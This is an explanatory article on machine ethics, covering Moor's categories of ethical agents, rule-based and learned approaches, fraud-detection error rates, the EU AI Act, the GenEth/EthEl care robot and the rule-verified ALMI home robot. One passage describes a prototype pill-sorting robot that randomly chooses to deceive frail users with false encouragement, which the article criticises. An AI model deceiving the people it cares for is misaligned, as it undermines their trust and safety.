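# Building machines that behave ethically in elderly care, home help, banking and the courts

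## What it means for a machine to behave ethically, and where such machines are used

In machine ethics, philosophers and computer scientists study how to build computers and robots whose behaviour is morally acceptable. The field deals with what the machines themselves should do, such as whether a care robot should tell the doctor about a missed tablet or whether a bank's software should hold back a pensioner's payment. Older work in computer ethics dealt with what people do with their computers.

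Engineers can work on machines that behave ethically without first settling whether a machine can be truly moral. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set that question aside and described the engineering task as getting machines to act "as if they were moral agents". Similarly, an *ethically functional system* is one whose behaviour meets stated ethical requirements in its setting, whether or not it understands them. Stating those requirements is hard, though. Engineers are good at well-specified tasks, but as Allen and colleagues point out, moral behaviour has no clear specification because people disagree about it.

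### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The best-known way of sorting such machines comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes these:

- **Ethical impact agents** are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A bedside clock that gets a care-home resident to her tablets on time would count too. The category is so wide that few machines fall outside it.
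- **Implicit ethical agents** are machines whose designers built ethical limits into their behaviour, without giving them any reasoning about ethics. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, it checks that the account holds the money, and it often caps the day's withdrawals. It has no concept of theft or debt.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent ethical considerations and use them to choose among actions. A care robot would qualify if it weighed the harm of a missed dose against the patient's wish to be left alone, as the small humanoid robot Nao has done in a prototype, using a principle that a program called GenEth learned from ethicists' judgements.
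- **Full ethical agents** make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). A judge or a nurse is the ordinary example. Moor did not expect machines of this kind in the foreseeable future, if ever.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too high a target and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". He answered the objection that a machine needs consciousness to do ethics by noting that a chess program plays well without it, because it gets the right information and processes it well. He took more seriously the objection that ethics depends heavily on common sense, which computers lacked, so he expected explicit agents to do well enough only in a limited set of situations.

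An implicit agent seems to be enough for a cash machine, which can do very few things. Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that designers of simple applications can foresee every situation and program a response to each. Only a machine that will meet situations its designers could not foresee needs some way of evaluating its options. A robot that helps a frail person at home will eventually meet such a situation.

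Behaving ethically also takes more than competence. Moor imagines a robot perfectly able to decide what someone should eat at her next meal, but notes that she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to decide for herself.

### Functional morality

Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen classify machines on two scales rather than in Moor's four categories. One scale is autonomy, or how much the machine can do without a person operating it. The other is ethical sensitivity, or how well it can take in morally relevant information and respond to it. According to an account of their scheme in the magazine Yale Scientific, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it registers temperature and can switch on a furnace. A machine can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An aircraft's autopilot has a lot of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity, and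 the reverse is true of a program that only gives advice on medical ethics.

Wallach and Allen say a machine has *operational morality* when its designers fixed all its morally relevant behaviour in advance. They call a machine's capacity to assess a moral challenge and respond to it *functional morality*. This capacity comes in degrees and does not require consciousness.

When a patient refuses her medicine, a robot with operational morality does whatever its designers chose for refusals, perhaps repeating the reminder after ten minutes. A robot with functional morality would vary its response according to the drug, how many doses she has missed and how firmly she refused. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach placed the most advanced machines of the time at the operational level. A cash machine has only operational morality but can still be an ethically functional system.

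### Rules, learning and mixtures

There are three broad ways to build ethics into a machine, which Allen, Smit and Wallach call top-down, bottom-up and hybrid in *Artificial morality* (2005). They argue that each needs its own criteria for success.

In a top-down design, people write the rules before the machine goes into use. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe one that works as follows. The designers rank abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a strict order. When the machine faces a choice, a separate component labels each possible action with the principles it would breach. The machine then picks the action whose breaches are least serious in the ranking. Because the ranking never changes, engineers can check it thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Designers can also decide how strictly a rule binds.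 A hard constraint allows no breach at all. A soft one can give way to something weightier, and Allen and colleagues compare it to what philosophers call a *prima facie duty*, a duty that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. (SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, get their flexibility from written exceptions.)

The weak point is applying principles to real situations. The machine has to turn continuous sensor readings into yes-or-no statements before any rule can apply, and Charisi and colleagues note that designers usually have to reduce a term like "harm" to a single interpretation. Another difficulty is coding the machine's priorities correctly. In an experiment, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a humanoid robot with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, in order of priority: do not harm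 humans, obey them, and protect yourself. Every few seconds, an extra layer of software predicted the outcome of the robot's planned action and gave a penalty to any outcome that broke a law, with the heaviest penalty for harm to a human. If the predicted outcome carried a penalty, the software interrupted the plan and set the robot a new goal. The scheme worked only with carefully coded penalties. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers had programmed, calls it extremely fragile because one typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

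In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or feedback. One proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a reward for the right ones and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designers don't have to commit to an ethical theory, but they still have to decide what to reward. Nallur adds that the machine can learn only from what it can observe. If a care robot's sensors can't detect embarrassment, feedback won't teach it to spare a patient embarrassment. People also find it harder to predict what a learned system will do, or to work out why it did it.

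Learning from data is different from learning ethics. A credit-scoring model trained on a million past loans has learned which borrowers tended to repay, but it was not trained to judge whether refusing someone a loan on that basis is fair.

Hybrid designs combine rules with learning. Charisi and colleagues describe a machine that starts with rules or values and modifies them through experience, and a looser mixture in which rule-based reasoning and machine learning work side by side. For example, a bank might set a fixed rule that every transfer above a certain sum needs a second check, and use a learned fraud score for smaller transfers.

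The best design probably depends on how much people agree about the right answers. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends written rules for contexts where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. The rule "Do not pay out money from an empty account" is fairly uncontroversial, more so than "Do not nag".

### How such systems go wrong

Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California and didn't use one of his credit cards until he was close to the Pacific coast. When he tried to buy fuel with it, the pump rejected the card. The card company's computer had detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases along the way, and had automatically flagged his account. Allen called the company and explained himself to an employee, who removed the flag.

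Allen and colleagues tell the story to show that machines already make decisions that affect people's lives. It also illustrates two terms that matter in every setting. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the system flags as a problem, as happened at the pump. The opposite error, a *false negative*, is a real problem that the system misses. An *override* is a person's power to set aside the machine's output in a particular case, which the employee used.

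In an invented example, a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the event in question occurs, is 1%. The bank's software stops 200 payments, of which 80 are fraudulent and 120 are honest. The 120 honest payments it stopped are false positives, and the 20 fraudulent ones it let through are false negatives. The software caught 80% of the fraud, but 60% of the payments it stopped were honest. This happens because the base rate is low. When honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, even a small error rate among the honest ones means that many people are wrongly stopped.

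Now split the customers by age:

| | Over 70 | 70 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2,060 | 7,940 |
| Fraudulent payments | 44 | 56 |
| Payments stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped payments that were fraudulent | 40 | 40 |
| Fraudulent payments let through | 4 | 16 |
| Honest payments stopped | 60 of 2,016 (3.0%) | 60 of 7,884 (0.8%) |

The software is *calibrated*, which means that among people with the same score, the predicted event happens equally often in every group. In both columns, 40% of stopped payments are fraudulent, as are one in 490 of the payments that go through. But an honest customer over 70 is about four times as likely to have a payment stopped as an honest younger customer, because fraud is more common among older customers' payments (2.1% against 0.7%) and the software therefore stops a larger share of them. Calibration and an equal chance of being wrongly stopped are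 both reasonable requirements, but a system can meet one without meeting the other.

### Acting and advising

The card company's computer blocked the card on its own, and a person got involved only afterwards. Other systems give advice, and a person makes the decision.

In 2006 Michael Anderson and colleagues wrote an early explicit system that gave advice. The software derived general rules from training cases, with the aim of finding rules that trained biomedical ethicists would accept. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the software would treat his refusal as less than fully autonomous, since he might not foresee the consequences, and would advise the nurse to try again to change his mind. It also gave the reasoning behind its advice, which the nurse was free to ignore.

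A machine that gives advice seems safer than one that acts, because a person stands between the output and the patient, but how much safer depends on what that person does with the advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A nurse or judge who always follows the advice has in practice handed over the decision, even if it is still legally theirs. Conversely, a system that acts can leave people with a good deal of control if they can easily reach someone to override it, as with Allen's card company.

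### What is in use in 2026

In elderly care, companion robots talk with older people and remind them about medicines and appointments. In home help, robot vacuum cleaners are common, but robots that fetch things and assist people are much rarer. Developers have begun to control some of these robots with *language models*, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or, in a robot, plans and commands. Some public agencies also use algorithms to decide how many hours of home care a person receives.

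Banks use credit scores to help decide who gets a loan, and their software stops payments that look fraudulent. Software agents that make payments on a customer's behalf are newer. Some American courts consult risk scores, of which COMPAS is the best known, when deciding bail and sentences. Some judges have also started to use language models in their work.

Most of these systems are implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. Their designers chose an objective and some limits, and the systems do not weigh one duty against another. On the available evidence, explicit ethical agents are still mostly prototypes. In 2009 Wallach described the field as largely philosophical reflection with a few experiments. In 2020 Nallur found many more techniques, but they were concentrated in very few domains, and there was no agreement on which ethical theory suits which domain. Researchers mostly tested their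 systems on set dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Nobody had tried the 2006 adviser with human users in the setting it was meant for.

A 2020 survey can't settle the matter for 2026, mainly because of language models. When asked about the patient and the antibiotic, a language model will write out considerations on both sides, which looks like explicit ethical reasoning. But developers typically shape a model's behaviour indirectly, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and do not build in any explicit representation of duties or harms. That would put most of these models closer to the implicit kind. A robot that acts on the moral reasons its language model has just written out is much harder to classify, and Moor's definitions don't clearly settle which kind it is.

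### The EU AI Act

European law classifies these systems by how people use them, and Czyszczoń (2025) has questioned how much regulatory value Moor's categories still have beside it. The EU AI Act treats certain uses as *high-risk* and places duties on the companies that provide such systems and the organisations that use them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main high-risk areas, listed in Annex III, include creditworthiness assessment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. These areas cover credit scoring and at least some of the tools that courts use. The Act does not apply to American courts or their use of COMPAS.

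The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices, Legal 500 gives 2 August 2028. That later date could apply to some care robots.

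Some duties were not postponed, including the duty to disclose AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems designed to interact with people must tell those people they are dealing with AI, which matters for a companion robot that chats with someone who has dementia. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market before the high-risk duties apply to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though the rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that keeps using a credit-scoring system from 2026 without significantly changing its design may therefore stay outside the high-risk duties even after December 2027.

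## A care robot that ranks its actions by a learned ethical principle

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on a robot that decides what to do when an older person refuses medicine. It can accept the refusal, remind the person again later or tell a nurse. It chooses by scoring each action against a list of duties and comparing the scores using a general principle, which makes it an explicit ethical agent. A program derived that principle from example cases on which ethicists agreed.

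The work grew out of the 2006 program that advised nurses about patients who refused treatment. The Andersons then developed EthEl, a system for medicine reminders, and GenEth, a program that helps ethicists work out principles for any area. They and Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute later used the same method to control a Nao robot with a wider range of tasks.

### Duties that can conflict

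The Andersons started with utilitarianism. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes their early program Jeremy, in which the user rated how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that outcome was. Jeremy then recommended the action with the best overall balance. They came to doubt this approach, particularly because of concerns about fairness, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross.

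Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm. In care, the usual ones are to avoid harming the patient, to benefit her and to respect her autonomy. When duties conflict, Ross thought people see by intuition which one matters more, so he gave no formula. A robot needs a formula, and to find one the Andersons borrowed a method from John Rawls, as they explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now. The method is to generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the resulting principle on further cases, and repeat until the principle and the intuitions agree.

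### How GenEth learns a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) begins with ethically relevant features, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Each feature gives rise to a duty, either to minimise it (harm) or to maximise it (respect for autonomy). *GenEth* represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. The number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it, and its size shows the degree.

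In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a patient who refuses medicine and could be harmed without it. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or keep quiet.

| | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

Preventing harm matters more in this case, so notifying is the right answer. GenEth stores the difference, (2, −2), as an example of a better action compared with a worse one, and the reverse, (−2, 2), as an example of a worse action compared with a better one.

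The program learns from these examples by inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends the method for ethics because it can learn from a few examples and people can read the rules it produces.

Anderson and Anderson show the procedure with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him alone. Leaving him alone scores the same as taking control on preventing collisions and staying in lane, and two degrees better on autonomy, which gives (0, 0, 2). GenEth starts with a rule that accepts every comparison and tightens it until it rejects the reverse comparison, (0, 0, −2), and requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough to do this.

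In the next case, (0, 2, −2), the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The autonomy requirement would wrongly reject this, so GenEth adds an alternative under which a gain of at least 1 in staying in lane is enough, whatever happens to autonomy. It also restricts the original rule to comparisons in which staying in lane gets worse by at most one degree.

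GenEth detects a contradiction when the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to find a feature that differs between the cases, or allow a wider range of degrees so that the scores can differ.

### When to tell a nurse

For medicine reminders, GenEth learned a principle for choosing between notifying an overseer and not notifying. Let H, B and A be the differences in preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy, each calculated as the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying. The robot should notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

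- H ≥ 1
- B ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1

Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to 1, so H and A can range from −2 to 2. Scores for benefit run from −2 to 2, so B can be as high as 4. The long condition mainly covers cases where notifying barely interferes with the patient's wishes.

Suppose a patient refuses a painkiller and will soon be in a lot of pain without it. The differences are (2, 0, −2). Because H is at least 1, the robot notifies a nurse, even though this reduces the patient's autonomy by two degrees.

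If the tablet would make her a bit more comfortable but missing it would do no harm, the differences are (0, 2, −2). H is below 1, B is below 3 and A is below −1, so no condition holds and the robot accepts her refusal for now. Reversing the comparison gives (0, −2, 2), which meets the long condition, so not notifying is better.

The robot accepts the refusal only "for now" because the scores change with time. According to Misselhorn, EthEl recalculates them from information that a doctor or nurse enters: when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, when that harm would begin, and the greatest benefit of taking it in relation to the time that has passed. A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, which is too often for a vitamin tablet and too late for some heart drugs.

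Anderson and Anderson imagine EthEl at work in a care home. A resident who is in the middle of a conversation says he will take his medicine later. EthEl accepts this and goes back to visiting other residents. Later, information from a doctor indicates that he will soon be in a lot of pain, so EthEl reminds him again. When he ignores both the reminder and EthEl's explanation, EthEl tells a nurse, because the harm is now closer even though he has been equally unwilling throughout.

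### The Nao robot

In a 2010 Scientific American article, the Andersons described a first demonstration of a robot that used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient about medicine. The robot was a Nao, which is about 58 cm tall and can walk, talk, grasp objects and recognise faces.

The later version has more to decide. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give it six possible actions and seven duties. The robot works from ten yes-or-no observations, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a reminder, whether the patient has refused medicine and whether she has been still for a long time. From these it fills in a table of scores. In one of their examples, three duties (minimising harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility) score 0 for every action, and the other four look like this:

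| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Looking for a task would do more good and charging would leave the robot more ready for use, but only the reminder keeps a commitment.

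Because the robot ranks all its actions, the principle can lead it to go and help someone, which software that only blocks forbidden actions cannot do. The robot can also explain its choice by identifying the condition that decided it, and a person can trace that condition back to the cases GenEth learned it from.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson checked what GenEth had learned with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, which compared its choices with those of ethicists given the same dilemmas. The test had 28 questions in four areas: medicine reminders, whether to try again after a patient refuses treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the program's.

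GenEth's dilemmas each have two possible actions, so random guessing would have matched about half of the ethicists' answers, far less than GenEth's 88%. However, about 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had trained on, and it builds its principles to fit every training case. One of the five ethicists, who also worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Individually, they disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times.

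The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment, but there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it. The Andersons reply that this area is so sensitive that a machine is unlikely to work in it anyway. This is a reasonable answer for life-saving treatment, but it is less convincing for a robot that reminds people to take medicine, because refusing a tablet is also refusing treatment, though usually a less serious case.

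The Andersons expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It probably would, but the test would then show less, because noticing which features matter is a large part of good judgement. Written questions also cannot test whether a robot in a patient's room would notice those features.

### Where the scores come from

In a real room, unlike in a test question where the situation is already described, the robot has to find out what is happening before it can score its possible actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviewed several machines that reason about ethics, including this one, and found that their case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or had the information supplied.

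The Nao's ten observations are very simple. "Refused medication" is either true or false, so it is true both of a woman who has thought about the side effects and decided against the drug and of a man who thinks he has already taken it. The 2006 adviser took into account whether a refusal was fully autonomous, but none of the ten observations covers that.

The Andersons answer that things such as time and probability don't belong in the principle, and that other parts of the system should work out each current score and how certain it is. This keeps the principle short and readable, but it leaves the hardest part of the job to components that nobody has built well yet. If those components get the scores wrong, the robot can rank its actions wrongly even with a good principle.

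It's also unclear what should count as a feature. Dennis and Fisher point out that the Nao's list includes both "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, and the abstract "good". Misselhorn finds the three duties in the medicine principle too coarse. They don't separate physical health from psychological wellbeing, for example. She also doubts that dignity, privacy or enjoyment can be turned into numbers and traded off against each other.

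GenEth partly addresses this because it can add features and degrees when cases require them. The Andersons also say they proved in 2006 that giving each duty a fixed weight can't capture how duties interact, so the principle uses separate conditions instead of simply adding up the scores. But extra degrees help only if people can assign them consistently. Two nurses might reasonably disagree about whether a missed dose means a benefit difference of 2 or 3, and the robot's decision could depend on which number is used.

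### Cases the program never saw

GenEth keeps its rules as loose as the training cases allow, so that they also cover new cases. Anderson and Anderson call the resulting verdicts provisional, and the published medicine principle shows why. If the differences are (0, 3, −2), notifying would prevent no harm, bring a large benefit and go against the patient's wishes. Notifying passes because the benefit difference is 3. But the reverse comparison, (0, −3, 2), meets the long condition, so not notifying passes too. The principle therefore treats the two actions as equally good. In the Andersons' design the robot may then pick either, so whether a nurse hears about the refusal would be arbitrary.

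The medicine principle can also fail to put more than two actions in a consistent order. If three actions differ only in their autonomy scores, which are −1, 0 and 1, then under this principle the action scoring −1 is at least as good as the one scoring 0, which is at least as good as the one scoring 1. Yet the action scoring −1 is not as good as the one scoring 1. This doesn't matter when the only options are to notify or not, and the Nao with six actions has more duties to weigh. Still, Anderson and Anderson want principles that can sort a whole list of actions, and a principle can fit all the training cases without doing so.

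### Experts or the person receiving care

GenEth needs correct answers to learn from, and the Andersons get them from ethicists. They accept that ethicists disagree about a lot, but think that hard cases get most of the attention, as disasters do in the news, and that this hides wide agreement on ordinary cases. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) add that we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The Andersons don't want machines to make the kinds of decisions on which ethicists do disagree.

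Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, questions whether there are experts in ethics in the relevant sense. Ross relied on the intuitions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", and the Andersons replaced them with specialists. Misselhorn argues that reasonable people weigh values differently, and that the person receiving care should have most of the say when a decision mainly affects her. It would be paternalistic for experts to decide without her. The learned principle is also the same for everyone, so the robot will treat two residents identically if they refuse the same tablet in the same circumstances, even if one has feared illness all her life and the other cares far more about being left alone. In later work the Andersons gave some weight to public opinion, which Misselhorn says only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

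As an alternative, she proposes a care system called a *moral avatar* that follows its user's own values. Designers would interview older people about what matters to them in care, then write scenarios in which those values conflict, such as how soon a robot should check on someone who hasn't moved for a while. Each new user would choose between options in these scenarios, and the system would build a profile of how the user ranks values such as autonomy, health and privacy. It would apply the profile to new situations and adjust it over time, and the user could always override it.

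One objection is that people's stated values can be distorted. Some old people ask for very little because they feel useless or undeserving. Misselhorn proposes discussing this with them in interviews and focus groups rather than letting experts decide for them.

Misselhorn has the better case when a competent adult's refusal mainly affects herself. But she intends her system for people who are physically frail and not cognitively impaired, and many people need medicine reminders because their memory is failing. Someone else has to set at least some of the values for them, and a principle that ethicists have examined is easier to check than a profile inferred from confused answers. GenEth could combine the two approaches by treating a patient's settled wishes as an extra feature, though ethicists would still decide how much those wishes count.

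### Using several ethical theories

Another response to disagreement is to give the robot several ethical theories. Chen, Arkin and colleagues designed a Nao robot that helps older adults practise sorting their pills (*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*). Learners with memory problems can get frustrated and give up, so the robot has to decide whether to give an honest assessment or false encouragement.

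The researchers surveyed 22 ethics experts to build sets of cases for five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. They built another set from the answers of 100 members of the public. Someone chooses in advance which set the robot will use. During a session, the robot records whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether she is calm or frustrated, then finds the closest case in the chosen set. It then chooses at random between being honest with her and deceiving her, with odds taken from the survey answers.

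Whoever sets up the robot still has to choose an ethical theory, because this design makes the theory a setting. The random choice is also odd. If the survey gave honesty a 70% chance, the same person doing equally well in the same mood would hear the truth on some days and a white lie on others. That reflects how divided the respondents were, but none of them recommended it. Two yes-or-no facts also seem very little to go on when deciding whether to deceive someone about her medicines, since a mistake in sorting the medicines could be dangerous.

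Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a model that combines ethical theories in a single judgement by weighing a person's character, the quality of the action and the likely consequences. Designers don't have to pick one theory in advance, but they still have to decide how much each consideration counts, which is the problem the Andersons' method tries to solve.

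These designs are still far from being used in ordinary care. The Andersons describe their Nao as a prototype. Misselhorn's system was only a plan in 2019, and Chen and colleagues had not yet tested theirs with people when they described it. According to Misselhorn, several prototypes of autonomous home-care robots existed as of January 2024, but none were on the market.

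## A home-assistance robot bound by written rules that software can check

The Andersons' robot works out which duty matters most each time it acts. People can instead settle conflicts between duties in advance and write their decisions down as rules. Software can then search the rules for mistakes, and check the robot's design against them, before the robot works with a patient.

ALMI is a prototype home robot of this kind, designed for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It is built on PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the user cooks a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use ALMI to illustrate a five-stage process: listing the robot's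 capabilities, writing rules, checking the rules, building them in, and verifying the robot. They think the developers should cancel the robot if a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, and they consider cancellation a good outcome in that case.

ALMI does less ethical reasoning than a robot that uses GenEth's principle. It does not work out whether safety outweighs autonomy after a fall, because the people who wrote its rules have already decided. It still qualifies, though barely, as an explicit ethical agent, because it keeps those decisions in a separate set of rules and consults them when it acts.

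### From a principle to a rule

The developers chose ALMI's two tasks with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. They then listed what the robot needs to detect and do. Some of these capabilities are events, which happen at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm or a call for help. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy.

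Ethics affects this list from the start. A camera that can detect a fall also films someone in her own home, which raises a privacy problem. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell needs a way to get help. Later research into ALMI's ethical requirements led to its check on whether the user is busy.

In the second stage, a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers and users turns principles into rules. No sensor can measure autonomy, so the group needs a *proxy*, something measurable to use in its place. ALMI's proxy is the user's assent, and the robot uses speech recognition to find out whether the user agrees to a call.

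Each SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and, where needed, exceptions, introduced by "when", "then" and "unless". An exception is also known as a *defeater*, because it cancels or replaces the rule's normal response. In plain words, the three sample rules for ALMI are:

- **Meals:** when it is mealtime, then tell the user within 10 minutes, unless she is busy, then remind her later.
- **Smoke:** when the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
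- **Falls:** when someone is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, then make no call for 4 minutes.

A fuller set for ALMI, listed in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), has 39 rules and 8 defeaters.

"Unless" is less clear than it looks. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't settle what happens when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. A robot's rule therefore needs to state what to do in the exceptional case. Their example is a care-home robot that opens the curtains when a resident asks, unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. In logic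 this becomes three separate rules:

- asked and dressed → open
- asked, undressed and not distressed → keep closed and explain
- asked, undressed and distressed → open

Exactly one of them applies whenever she asks, so a programmer doesn't have to guess what the author meant.

### Two faults in three short rules

Suppose the user falls at 6.00 while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone. The falls rule now forbids a call until 6.04. At 6.01 the smoke alarm sounds, and the smoke rule requires a call by 6.03, so the robot has to break one of the two rules.

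Calinescu and colleagues report this conflict but give inconsistent times for it. Their table of rules blocks calls for four minutes, but in their explanation they describe a three-minute block and say the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. If the block lasts B minutes and the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute s + 2. The rules conflict only if that deadline comes before the block ends, so s must be less than B − 2.

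| Length of the block | Alarm times that make both rules impossible to obey |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes (table) | Less than 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes (explanation) | Less than 1 minute after the fall |
| 1 minute (repair) | None |

An alarm two and a half minutes after the fall would cause no conflict even with the longer block, because the robot could wait until the block ended and still call in time.

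Calinescu and colleagues suggest the repair in the last row. It works if the alarm follows the fall. But if the alarm sounds first, and the user falls and refuses a call 90 seconds into the robot's two minutes, the one-minute block lasts past the deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this.

The repair also has an ethical drawback, because the user's refusal now prevents a call for only one minute instead of four. After that, the rules neither require a call nor forbid one. The developers could have kept the four minutes and added an exception for smoke, which would protect her refusal when there is no fire. People still have to choose between such repairs after software finds a conflict.

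The second fault is more dangerous. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the original falls rule forbids the robot to call for exactly the person who most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues' repair is to block the call only if the user does not assent *and* is responsive:

| After the fall, the user | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
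| Refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The developers then return to the first stage, because ALMI now needs a way to detect whether someone is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to look for a reaction.

One tool finds the timing conflict by translating the rules into a mathematical notation for systems that react to events over time, then searching for sequences of events in which two rules clash. It also finds redundant rules, where obeying one always means obeying the other. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, finds the problem with the unconscious user by translating the whole set of rules into logic and checking it against lists of things the robot must be able to do and harms it must prevent. It can find that the rules are too strict or too weak, but only in ways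 that someone has thought to list. It would have missed the fault in the falls rule if nobody had written down that the robot must help an unresponsive person.

These tools also have to make sense to lawyers and carers. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports that new features helped people understand and resolve faults in four case studies, though only four people took part. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model for the same purpose and demonstrates this on a conflict between two of ALMI's rules.

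### Building the rules in and verifying the robot

In the fourth stage, the developers train the robot on examples labelled as following or breaking a rule, such as responses to a fall with and without the user's assent. They also turn the rules into guardrails, separate software that monitors the robot and restricts its actions. Because the guardrails are separate, the developers can change a rule about consent without retraining the whole robot.

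Mistakes can return at this point. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for falls as preventing a call unless the user assents, leaving out the responsiveness check they have just added. A programmer who worked from that sentence would bring back the fault in which the robot makes no call when the user is unconscious. The same description lets a smoke alarm override the block, which is sensible but isn't in the written rules.

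The fifth stage checks the robot's design. Engineers draw a model of how the robot behaves, and software searches the model for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. In the example for ALMI, the engineers have accidentally made the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The software finds this sequence:

1. At mealtime the user is free, so the robot tells her, and a minute later it starts fetching ingredients.
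2. She falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass before she assents and the robot calls for help.

The robot makes the call five minutes after the fall, but the rule allows only four. None of its individual actions is wrong, and the user agrees to the call. If the robot had dropped the ingredients immediately, it would have called after about two minutes. An ordinary test could easily miss this delay, because it occurs only when someone falls at a particular point in another of the robot's tasks.

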